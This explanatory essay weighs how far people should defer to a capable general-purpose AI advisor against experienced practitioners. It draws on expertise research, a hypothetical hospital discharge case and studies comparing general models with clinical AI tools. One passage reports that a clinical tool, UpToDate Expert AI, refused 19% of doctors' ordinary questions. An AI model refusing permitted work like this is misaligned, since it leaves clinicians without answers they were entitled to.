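# How far to defer to a highly capable AI advisor that lacks experience of the field

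## What general ability and domain grounding are

Companies train general-purpose AI models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, for broad use rather than for one job. People ask them about medicines, contracts, repairs and prices, and then have to decide how much weight to give the answers relative to the judgement of someone who has worked in the field.

When people can check an advisor's answer, they don't have to decide how far to trust the advisor. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Within a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann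 Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checking programs had accepted the proof.

Advice on what a particular diabetic patient should eat, or what a particular shop should charge for bread, cannot be checked immediately. Its effects show up weeks later in the patient's blood sugar or the shop's takings, mixed with the effects of everything else that happened in the meantime.

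Nobody had to understand the proof to check it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without an error, while his own 265-page guide still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove. But a person did have to confirm that the theorem at the top of the code was the right one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how the statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is at least 3. A natural-looking Lean version omits "positive", and since zero is a natural number in Lean, a = b = c = 0 makes the statement false. The post also reports that, of 290 papers OpenAI released with Lean code, around 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem at all. For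 the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already checked the statement because it was in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

### General ability

General ability is skill at reasoning and learning that carries across many fields. Researchers look for it in AI models much as psychologists do in people, by collecting many models' results on many benchmarks (standard tests) and calculating how much of the variation a single underlying factor could explain. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4% for a recent set of leading models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest of the three figures, 90%, and compares it with the 40–60% that psychologists usually attribute to general intelligence in humans.

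That last comparison calls for some caution because the 90% comes from only 19 models and five tests. Elsewhere in the same data, a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Any sample that mixes weak and strong models will also tend to produce a large common factor, since the strong ones do better at nearly everything. Still, three analyses with different models and tests point the same way, so general ability in this sense looks real.

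Models with similar general ability are not interchangeable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) shows that a single capability score predicts benchmark results well, but it also cites an analysis that found a second pattern, common among Claude models, of strong coding with poor vision and mathematics. Such profiles can go out of date quickly.

The larger limit for someone who wants advice is that the tests rank models against one another on tasks that somebody has written down. A high score is good evidence that a model will cope with an unfamiliar written problem, but much weaker evidence about how it will handle a decision when a lot of what matters isn't written down. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, allows that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

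### Domain grounding and its three parts

Domain grounding is what someone has from working in a field. It has three parts. Recorded knowledge is what the field has written down in books, guidelines, manuals and papers, such as a bread recipe. Local facts are facts about a particular patient, firm, site or moment that no general source contains, such as that a baker's oven runs twenty degrees hot. Practised judgement is skill that people learn by acting in a field and seeing the results, and that they often find hard to put into words, such as knowing by touch when dough has been kneaded enough.

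The classic account of local facts comes from economics. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) argued against central planning on the ground that much useful knowledge is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Hayek's examples include a machine that stands partly idle, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and a shipper who knows which steamers are sailing half empty. People learn such facts on the job, after their theoretical training. Hayek thought that this knowledge could not reach a planner as statistics, because compiling statistics means lumping together items that differ in location, quality and other particulars, and the decision may depend on those differences. He also thought that the "man on the spot" should not decide on local knowledge alone, because that person needs to know how the decision fits into the wider system,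 which local experience does not teach.

Practised judgement is harder to define, so an example helps. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes early attempts to build the TEA laser, a type of high-voltage gas laser. Scientists who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a group that owned a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This worked because it kept one lead short, but a builder could follow the habit without knowing why. The explanation, that a long lead has too much inductance, became widely understood and written down only later.

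### What a model gets from text, and what it does not

A language model, the kind of program behind GPT, Claude and Gemini, learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Its strength is therefore recorded knowledge, since it takes in far more writing on medicine, law and engineering than any one person could read.

Few local facts are published, so most are missing from a model's training text, and reasoning cannot recover them. A model trained on every guideline on hospital discharge would still lack the fact that the ward's lift broke this morning. Someone has to enter such facts or connect the model to records that contain them.

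The answer is less clear for practised judgement. Collins and Thorne hold that experts pass it on largely in conversation, within small groups that a model never joins. Their main evidence is a 2014 study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One called it professionally done, but they declined to pursue it, for reasons that included an unknown author, an unfamiliar journal and something about the style. Collins and Thorne concede that a model might stumble on similar criteria through written sources alone. They also argue that models seem to get cleverer because people write more down, not because the models reason better. Claude's 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis refutes that claim, since no written source contained a proof for it to absorb. Their point about access to conversation does not depend on that claim.

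Models also get some practice, because companies train them by trial and error on tasks that a computer can mark, especially mathematics and programming. Work on a hospital ward or in a shop has no such automatic marking, which is one reason to expect the gap between general ability and practised judgement to be widest in such settings.

An experiment on mathematics tutoring suggests that text can still convey some practised judgement if it records what experts did. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 320 short exchanges in which a child makes a mistake, each with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's. They asked it to extract the steps the experts were following. They compared these steps with a set the model produced from its training alone and a set earlier researchers had drawn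 from interviews with four expert tutors. The model then wrote replies to new mistakes using each set. On a ten-point scale, replies guided by the steps from the exchanges scored 0.28 points higher than those guided by the steps from training alone, and 0.25 points higher than those guided by the steps from the interviews. The steps from the exchanges also helped novice human tutors most.

The experts knew more than they managed to tell the interviewers. But the effects are small, and GPT-4o did most of the scoring. In a check against experienced human tutors, the tutors agreed well with one another on overall quality. The clearest gain was in how caring the replies were, and gains in usefulness were less certain. The scores measured the quality of the replies, not what the children learned. The result also depended on recordings of the experts at work, which few wards or shops make.

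### A hospital case

An invented case will make the choice concrete. The manager of a regional hospital is short of beds. On one medical ward a rule says that patients over 75 do not go home after four in the afternoon; they stay until the next morning's round. The manager describes the rule and the ward's occupancy to a general-purpose model and asks whether to change it. The answer recommends dropping the rule for patients who meet a list of clinical criteria, cites several studies, and gives 90% confidence that readmissions will not rise. (Whether such percentages match how often the answers turn out right is the question of calibration.)

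A nurse with twenty years on the ward disagrees. She points out that the last bus to the villages leaves at five and that the only pharmacy that stayed open late closed in the spring. She adds that some patients who meet every criterion on a list still don't look right to her in the afternoon, though she can't say exactly what she sees, and that she is usually glad to have kept them.

The bus and the pharmacy are local facts, which the manager could give the model in a sentence. Her eye for patients is practised judgement if it is as good as she believes, but she may be remembering the two bad discharges and forgetting the two hundred good ones. The model's answer draws on recorded knowledge that neither she nor the manager has read. The manager trained in finance, so he cannot settle the clinical question himself.

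### Deferring and checking

Deference means letting an advisor's view shift or replace your own because of who or what gave it, without checking the reasons yourself. The manager can treat the model's answer in five ways.

| Degree | What the manager does with the answer |
|---|---|
| Ignore | Sets it aside and decides as he would have done anyway |
| Consult | Mines it for questions and arguments, and believes only what he has confirmed elsewhere |
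| Give weight | Lets it shift his view, alongside the nurse's objection and his own reasons |
| Follow unless there is a reason not to | Changes the rule, unless he finds something specific against the advice, such as a relevant fact that the model lacked |
| Follow outright | Changes the rule and stops considering the nurse's objection or his own doubts |

Strictly speaking, deference begins when a manager gives weight to the model's advice, since a manager who merely consults the model believes nothing on its authority. Philosophers disagree about how much deference a reliable advisor deserves. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) defends a version of the view that people should follow such an advisor unless they have a reason not to.

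Checking is different from deferring, though in practice people often do both. The manager is checking when he recomputes how many beds the change would free, or opens the studies to see whether the answer reports their findings correctly. It makes no difference to these checks whether the advice came from a famous model or a stranger. He is deferring if he cannot tell whether the patients in those studies resemble his own and relies on the answer's assurance that they do.

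Most people who accept the Riemann proof are also deferring, but to the Lean community and its checking programs rather than to Claude. Williams notes that the proof could be wrong only if all those programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The manager has no equivalent check. He can check only peripheral parts of the problem, and he must either take someone's word for the central prediction, that patients will be as safe at home by evening as after another night on the ward, or do without it.

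### The two costs

The manager can go wrong by following a confident error or by rejecting advice that was better than his own judgement. Lange sets out both dangers in principle, without figures, but a simple example shows how they trade off. Suppose the manager asks the model 100 yes-or-no questions in a year, and its answer differs from his own first view on 30 of them. Whom he follows matters only for those 30. If the model is right on 20 of them, he would get 10 decisions wrong by always following it and 20 wrong by never following it. Always following it then looks better, unless the 10 errors do far more harm than the 20, or he can tell in advance which of the model's answers are wrong.

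Some of these harms are also easier to see than others. If the hospital sends a frail man home at six and readmits him at midnight, someone writes an incident report, but nobody writes one when a woman spends the night on a trolley in the emergency department because a patient well enough to leave is in the bed she needs. An institution that learns only from its incident reports will therefore gradually reject more advice, whether or not the advice is good.

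The manager first needs to establish what the nurse's experience adds and how well the model has done on similar questions. He also needs to interpret the model's stated confidence, look for the errors that missing grounding tends to cause, and give the model the facts it lacks. He can then decide how much weight to give the advice, resolve the conflict with the nurse, guard against trusting the model too much or too little, and set rules for the next time the hospital asks.

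## Establish what experience adds in the field

The nurse has worked on her ward for twenty years, and the manager has to decide how much weight to give that experience against the model's advice. Working in a field makes people much better at some tasks and barely better at others, so he needs to know which kind of task this is. He also needs to know how far general ability can substitute for experience, since the model has a great deal of general ability but no experience of ward work.

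### When practice produces skill

Psychologists used to give two very different accounts of expert judgement. Gary Klein studied professionals at work, such as fire crew commanders, and came to admire their intuitions. Daniel Kahneman ran experiments in which professionals' intuitions went wrong in predictable ways. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, the two tried to work out when each account holds, and were surprised to agree about most of it.

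Some researchers treat intuition as recognition. Fire commanders rarely compare options. They usually think of one plan, imagine carrying it out, and change it only if they foresee a problem. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could pick out babies who were developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Interviewers asked them about particular cases and identified a set of signs. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and built a training course on them. This put what the nurses had learned through practice into a recorded form that an AI model can use.

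Skill of this kind develops only under two conditions. The field has to contain valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what will happen next or what different actions will lead to. People also need the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

A burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives some sign of it, and so does a baby who is about to fall ill. But if public information predicted a share price, traders would already have acted on it and moved the price. Kahneman and Klein therefore trust a fire commander's feeling about a floor more than a trader's feeling about a stock. A field's validity is how reliably its cues predict outcomes, and it can be high even when individual outcomes are uncertain. Poker, for example, has high validity because a skilled player makes better bets, though the player still loses many hands.

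Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he spread the disease and made his predictions come true.

Good conditions don't guarantee learning either. *Expertise*, a chapter of course notes on decision making, describes a 1991 experiment in which 72 business students each made twenty offers for a company of unknown value. They saw the result after every offer but generally lost money, and only five worked out that the best offer was zero. Larrick and Feiler (2015) add in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people stop improving when their cases no longer challenge them, so a doctor can see easy cases for 10,000 hours without getting better at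 hard ones.

### Skill at one task and not at the next

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, offered an explanation of why researchers had reached such different verdicts on experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields like physics, where the objects of study hold still. Kahneman and Klein reproduce the occupations he sorted:

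| Evidence on experienced practitioners | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good performance | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor performance | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
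| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

The occupations in which experts perform well tend to have predictable outcomes, plenty of practice, good feedback, and subject matter that doesn't change while the expert examines it. This classification is based on research from before 1992, and an occupation's place in it can change if its instruments or feedback improve.

The bottom row matters most for the hospital. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise, and they think it is the norm. An auditor may be skilled at checking accounts receivable but much weaker at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced, though both judgments draw on the same knowledge of the firm.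 Nobel laureates who pronounce on subjects outside their own are a more extreme case. Both outsiders and the professionals themselves find it hard to see where the expertise ends.

So the manager should ask which judgements the nurse has made many times and then seen the results of, because asking whether she is an expert is too broad.

### Where experts predict badly

The best-known evidence of failure comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about fifteen years collecting experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his 2005 results, highly educated and experienced specialists forecast political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the field rather than the people, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast far ahead. To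 illustrate, they ask how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

That inference goes a little further than the data. Tetlock's results show that experience didn't help. They are also good evidence that no cue known to specialists works over long periods, but they can't rule out cues that nobody had yet found.

In some fields, a little training helps but further seniority doesn't. Slate Star Codex's *SSC Journal Club* (2016) discusses a study in which people forecast the results of an experiment. Academics, including PhD students, did better than undergraduates and members of the public. But full professors with many citations did no better than PhD students, and psychologists did no better than academics from other disciplines. The experts had expected both seniority and the right discipline to matter.

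Simple formulas often beat experts in fields with weak cues. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies comparing human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with basic statistical formulas. The formulas won almost every time, though they used only part of the information the clinicians had. Kahneman and Klein also cite a 2000 review of 136 such studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine. The formulas did better in 63, the two were about even in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8.

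The main reason seems to be that people are inconsistent. In a 1970 study, 29 clinicians judged from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher then built a formula for each clinician that weighted the scores as that clinician did. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they copied, because a formula gives the same answer to the same case every time.

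A formula requires someone to know which variables matter, collect many similar cases, measure the outcome, and notice when conditions change. A hospital might be able to do all of this for readmissions, but it could hardly do so for a merger with the hospital in the next town, because that happens only once.

### Why an expert's confidence is a poor guide

As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt he had got to know each candidate and could tell how well they would do. The officer school's results showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as confident when he assessed the next candidates.

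He and Klein explain why. A wrong intuition comes to mind in the same way as a right one, so people can't tell from how it feels whether years of practice or a misleading association produced it. Their confidence depends largely on how consistent the evidence is, even when it is weak and several items repeat the same information.

*Thinking about the information basis of analysis* (2012), a blog post, quotes a description by Richards Heuer, who wrote about the psychology of intelligence analysis, of an experiment with eight experienced racetrack handicappers (people who estimate horses' chances). Each handicapper chose the facts he would most want from a list of 88 about horses' past performance, then forecast races with 5, 10, 20 and 40 items of information. On average they were as accurate with 5 items as with 40, but all of them grew more confident as they got more. A long, well-informed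 explanation can therefore raise an expert's confidence, and probably the listener's too, without improving the forecast.

The problem is widespread. Larrick and Feiler report that when people say they are 90% sure of a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. (Whether a model's stated 90% deserves more trust than a person's depends on data about that model's calibration.)

In Klein's experience, a better sign is that people resist questions outside their competence and know who would be better placed to answer, as weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists usually do. He and Kahneman link this habit to standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. If the nurse says she can judge whether a patient is fit to travel tonight but not next month, the manager has more reason to believe her about tonight.

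### How far general ability can replace experience

*A Day at the Races*, a 1986 study by Ceci and Liker, found that regular racegoers combined many variables in complex ways to pick winners, although some of them had low IQ scores. The study's 14 expert handicappers and 16 non-experts had almost the same average IQ, at 100.8 and 99.3. People often cite this as proof that expertise has nothing to do with intelligence.

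*Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) reports a reanalysis in which expert handicappers with higher IQs picked the top horse more often (a correlation of 0.35), while among non-experts the correlation was −0.25. With only 14 experts, a correlation of 0.35 is compatible with either no relationship or a strong one. A follow-up, *A day at the stock market* (Ceci, Rosenblum and de Bruyn), found that the handicappers' skill did not carry over to an unfamiliar setting until someone pointed out the similarity.

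In a much larger study, *Domain-Specific Knowledge and Memory Performance*, Schneider, Korkel and Weinert (1989) gave 576 German schoolchildren a thirteen-question quiz on the rules of football and important events in the game. Children who got at least eight right counted as experts. A test of verbal aptitude then divided both experts and novices into higher and lower groups. The children heard twice, while reading along, a story about a match, and later answered questions about it. The story left some facts for them to infer and contained a few contradictions, such as a young hero who was fast at one point and sluggish later.

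Knowledge of football clearly mattered more than aptitude. Low-aptitude experts remembered more, inferred more and found more contradictions than high-aptitude novices. In a second experiment, 185 children retold the story, which contained 36 ideas. Among the youngest, low-aptitude experts recalled 13.6 ideas on average and high-aptitude novices 9.4. High-aptitude experts recalled 13.9, barely more than the low-aptitude experts. Across the measures in this experiment, aptitude typically explained 1–3% of the variation between children, while knowledge usually explained more than 25%.

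Schneider and colleagues hesitated to generalise because the story was easy to follow. They suspected that general ability matters more when a task is hard and knowledge is thin. In line with this, among the oldest children, those with higher aptitude did find more of the contradictions. A reader can see that a boy can't be both fast and slow without knowing the rules of football.

A later experiment found a larger role for ability. Schneider and Bjorklund (1992), in *Expertise, aptitude, and strategic remembering*, asked children to sort and memorise lists of items, some of them related to football. Football experts with low IQs did about as well as novices with high IQs, so knowledge made up for lower ability. But experts with high IQs still did better than those with low IQs.

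Studies of adult work show a similar pattern. In one study of pilots and non-pilots that Hambrick and colleagues review, general ability explained 29% of the variation in how well people understood and recalled air traffic control commands. Aviation knowledge and flying hours explained a further 37%. Among 120 surgical trainees, year of training correlated with performance at 0.60, while tests of spatial ability averaged 0.28. When a study measures both ability and experience, knowledge and experience of the field usually explain more of the variation in performance than ability does. They are not fully separate from ability, though, because able people tend to learn what a job requires faster.

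### Ability, knowledge and years on the job

Employers want to know which applicants will do well, so personnel psychologists have studied the question with far larger samples. They usually correlate scores at hiring, or current employees' test scores, with supervisors' ratings. A correlation of 0 means the score is useless for prediction, and 1 means it predicts perfectly.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on how well selection methods predict job performance. General mental ability had a correlation of 0.51 with performance, based on data from more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs. The correlation was higher in professional and managerial jobs (0.58) and much lower in unskilled ones (0.23). For years of experience in the job, it was only 0.18.

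Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, then found a mistake in how the field had reached such figures. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its staff will differ less on the test than its applicants did, and this narrower range makes the test look less useful than it was. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. They had worked out the size of the adjustment from studies that tested applicants, and then applied it to all studies. But about 80% of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had almost never hired on the basis of that test alone, so the true adjustment was small. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, set the old and new estimates side by side:

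| Predictor of job performance | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample (doing a piece of the job) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Some personnel psychologists think the new figures understate what ability contributes because they leave out the adjustment. Newer data point the other way, and *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) puts the figure for ability at 0.22 in studies from this century.

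Either way, the number of years someone has worked has almost no value as a predictor, while tests of what the person knows and can do are among the best predictors. The manager should therefore give little weight to the nurse's twenty years in themselves, and a good deal to any evidence of what she learned during them.

That low figure for years averages over many jobs and mostly compares people who already have some experience, so it doesn't mean that beginners match veterans. Hambrick and colleagues analysed hands-on tests of 10,088 American military personnel in 31 jobs and found that experience counted for nearly as much as ability. On a common scale, the effect of ability was 0.21 and that of experience was 0.17. Ability still mattered as people gained experience. Its correlation with performance fell from 0.34 in the first year of service to about 0.2 in the second, then held roughly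 steady. An earlier report on the same project found that the group with the lowest ability scores never reached the level at which the highest-scoring group started.

### What these results can and cannot tell us about AI

Using any of these correlations as the weight for a model's advice would be a mistake, because they describe differences among people, and no person resembles a model that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but has never met a patient.

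The high-aptitude novices in the football study were clever children who didn't know the rules. A general-purpose model has read the rules and an enormous number of match reports, and would pass the study's quiz easily. If "knowledge of the field" means the recorded knowledge that the quiz measured, the study favours the model. Schneider and colleagues did not test whether children who had played for years could see something on the pitch that well-read children missed. That comparison would be closer to the choice between the model and the nurse.

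Models also turn ability into competence differently from people. Able people do well at work partly because they learn faster on the job, whereas a model has done most of its learning before anyone asks it for advice. It usually gets no feedback on how that advice turned out, such as whether a patient came back. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why models have become so good at mathematics and programming, where their training offers valid cues and instant, unambiguous feedback.

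Machines need valid cues as much as people do, because whether such cues exist depends on the field. If nothing available today predicts an outcome, more intelligence won't help. Where weak cues do exist, a model might find some that specialists have missed, since it has read across more literatures than any single practitioner knows. Simple formulas have outperformed specialists largely because they are consistent, but a general-purpose model may not share this advantage, since it can give different answers to the same case when someone rewords the question.

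### Skill that does not show up as prediction

Everything so far assumes that experts should be able to predict something. Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, disputes this in *Of the Evaluation of Expertise* (2020), a dialogue about the man who repairs his old slate roof. Shalizi doesn't care that the roofer can't predict, even in probabilities, where the roof will leak next year, how much it will leak, or how many slates will crack, because the roofer fixes the roof.

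He argues that what happens to a roof depends on the weather as well as the roof, and that roofers do not need to predict the weather. They need conditional knowledge, of the form "if we do this, that will follow". A roofer can diagnose a leak, choose a repair, and spot faults that would cause trouble in any normal Pittsburgh winter. In causal notation, the roofer may know Pr(Y | do(X = x)), the chance of outcome Y if someone takes action x, for every action that matters. The roofer may still have no idea of Pr(Y), the chance of Y when nobody has specified the action or the weather.

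Shalizi adds that control can hide a person's ability to predict. Suppose he looks at the sky, expects the house to become unbearably hot, and turns on the air conditioning. The house stays cool. Anyone scoring his forecast would mark it wrong, although the house would have become that hot if he had done nothing.

This is a good objection to judging practical people by forecasts like those Tetlock collected. It is much weaker against Kahneman and Klein, whose definition of validity already includes cues that predict the outcomes of possible actions. Roofing easily meets their conditions. Leaks have findable causes, and the next heavy rain shows whether the repair worked, which is why Shalizi trusts his roofer. A management consultant who said "I don't forecast, I only know what works" would still need to have seen many times what happened after clients took the advice.

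The point about control causes more trouble, as the nurse's case shows. She keeps back a patient who looks unwell to her, and he is fine in the morning. The night on the ward may have prevented a crisis, or he may have slept just as well at home. She sees only what happened after the choice she made, so she can count almost any quiet night as a success. Some of her feedback is more informative. If the patient gets worse overnight, the staff know within hours that her worry was sound.

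The manager could supplement her memory by recording, for some months, how concerned she is about each patient over 75 who goes home, including those the doctors discharge despite her doubts. Suppose that 4 of the 100 patients who looked well to her come back within a week, as do 6 of the 20 who looked unwell. She would then be noticing something that the doctors had not accounted for in their decisions. The test would leave out the patients who worried her most, since they would still be on the ward, but it would be far better evidence than her twenty years of service.

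### Sorting the question into parts

Most practical questions mix several kinds of problem, and experience helps more with some kinds than with others. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics on experts' and novices' judgments* argues that experts should have the largest lead over novices on moderately structured problems, and the smallest on highly structured and highly unstructured ones. That seems right, because experience can add little to a fully specified calculation and can't help with a question whose answer is unpredictable.

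| Part of the question | What deserves more weight | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable reasoning, such as arithmetic, logic and code | General ability | The result is only as good as the facts that went in |
| Recorded knowledge | General ability combined with wide reading, which favours the model | Specialists may do better where the literature is thin, very recent or in dispute |
| Local facts | Experience of the place, or its records | People's memories go out of date, so check whatever is easy to check |
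| Practised judgement | Experience, if the field has valid cues and this person has had clear feedback on this task | Without that feedback, years of service deserve little extra weight |
| Fields where nobody predicts well | Neither | Use a tested formula or past averages if they exist, and choose plans that survive a wrong forecast |

In the hospital, the model's advice deserves more weight on how many beds the new rule would free, which is a calculation, and on what studies have found about sending older patients home in the evening.

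The nurse's word is better evidence than the model's about the last bus and the closed pharmacy, and a timetable is better evidence than either.

The manager has some reason to take seriously her sense that a patient doesn't look right, because the neonatal nurses also noticed real signs that they couldn't at first describe. Fractionated expertise gives him a reason to limit his trust. She sees how patients fare overnight on the ward, so she may well be good at judging who is about to get worse. But she seldom hears what happens to people in the month after they leave, so he should treat her as an intelligent amateur when she predicts how they will do in that month.

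He should also be careful about replacing her judgement with the model's list of clinical criteria. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainees did better if they first read a list of the signs in the picture, but family doctors and dermatologists did worse, apparently because the list, though accurate, interfered with their usual way of looking. One experiment on skin diseases can't settle how to run a medical ward, but it suggests giving the criteria to new staff and asking the experienced nurse for her opinion of the patient before she reads them.

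Whether the rule is worth changing at all might depend on how many beds the region will need in ten years. Predicting that is much closer to the forecasts that Tetlock's experts did badly on, so neither the nurse's forecast nor the model's deserves much weight.

The model's main claim, that readmissions will not rise, doesn't fit in any single row because it depends on the studies, on the bus and the pharmacy, and on whether staff can pick out the patients who shouldn't go. The model gave one figure, 90%, for the whole claim, but doing well on some parts is no evidence that it can forecast readmissions on this ward.

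## Check the AI's record on questions like yours

Before he relies on the model's forecast about readmissions, the manager can ask how often such models have been right about similar questions. An advisor's validated range is the kinds of question on which somebody has measured its accuracy. If a model has been tested only on medical exams, its validated range doesn't include the questions doctors ask at work, and certainly not a manager's question about a discharge rule.

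Published tests are the obvious place to start. In June 2026, two teams compared general-purpose models with a specialist tool for doctors and got opposite results. Someone who read only one of the comparisons would have been confident in a conclusion that might be wrong.

### Two studies with opposite winners

Both teams tested OpenEvidence, a free AI search engine that uses medical journals to answer doctors' questions. One team also tested UpToDate Expert AI, an assistant from the publisher of a widely used clinical reference work.

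Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, published their study in *Nature Medicine* on 12 June. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a test in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 questions from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI released with rubrics listing the points that earn or lose marks. The last 100 were questions NYU clinicians had asked the hospital's private version of GPT during their work. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 beat both clinical tools on all three sets.

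For the 100 real questions, twelve doctors marked the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three doctors marked each answer. The journal's *Peer Review File* (2026) gives the averages:

| System | Average mark (1–4) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
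| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

The team included Google AI Overview, the free summary that appears above search results, as a baseline. All twelve doctors ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools.

UpToDate's low average may be misleading. The tool refused to answer 19% of the questions, while the general-purpose models refused 1–3%. If the doctors gave every refusal the lowest mark, the answers it did give averaged about 3.7, level with the best. A buyer can't tell from a single average whether a tool often declines to answer or answers badly.

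Later that month, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence during one week in June. The graders were 149 practising US doctors, who each judged answers to questions from their own specialty. They saw two anonymous answers side by side and, on each of five measures, chose the better one or called them about equal. The table shows each system's win difference, the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

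| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical usefulness | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Quality of sources | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of checking | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

These figures measure doctors' preferences, so +24.7 doesn't mean that OpenEvidence gave 25% more correct answers. When doctors compared it with GPT-5.5, they judged OpenEvidence more accurate in 45% of pairs and GPT-5.5 more accurate in 15%, and saw no difference in the other 40%. When Feng and colleagues counted only "much better" verdicts, OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

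### The objections and the replies

The NYU study changed a good deal before publication. Its first version, described in Vishwanath and Oermann (2025), tested older models and used only MedQA and HealthBench. One peer reviewer thought its flaws were too serious for ordinary revision to fix. OpenAI had written HealthBench, and its models were both marking the answers and among the top scorers. Both sets of questions were public, so the models might have seen the answers in training. The researchers had also typed questions into the clinical tools' websites by hand but used an API (a connection for programs) for the general-purpose models. A website can add hidden instructions or cut answers short. A second reviewer pointed out that such tests partly measure how new a model is, because companies update general-purpose models faster than clinical ones.

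In reply, the team added the 100 real questions, which had never been public, and had doctors mark the answers. They also replaced the single AI marker with a panel of three models from different companies. The clinical tools had no API, so the team couldn't query them in the same way as the others. They refused to even out the length and format of the answers, arguing that these are part of what a doctor gets. The critical reviewer was still uneasy about AI models marking AI models, and the team agreed to treat the doctors' marks as their main evidence.

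Spichak (2026) reports in *Generalist Versus Specialist* that after the study came out, OpenEvidence accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest and wrote to the journal demanding a retraction and a public apology. The company said that the NYU team had asked for API access to help build a competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after it refused. Oermann replied that the team stands by its results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal require.

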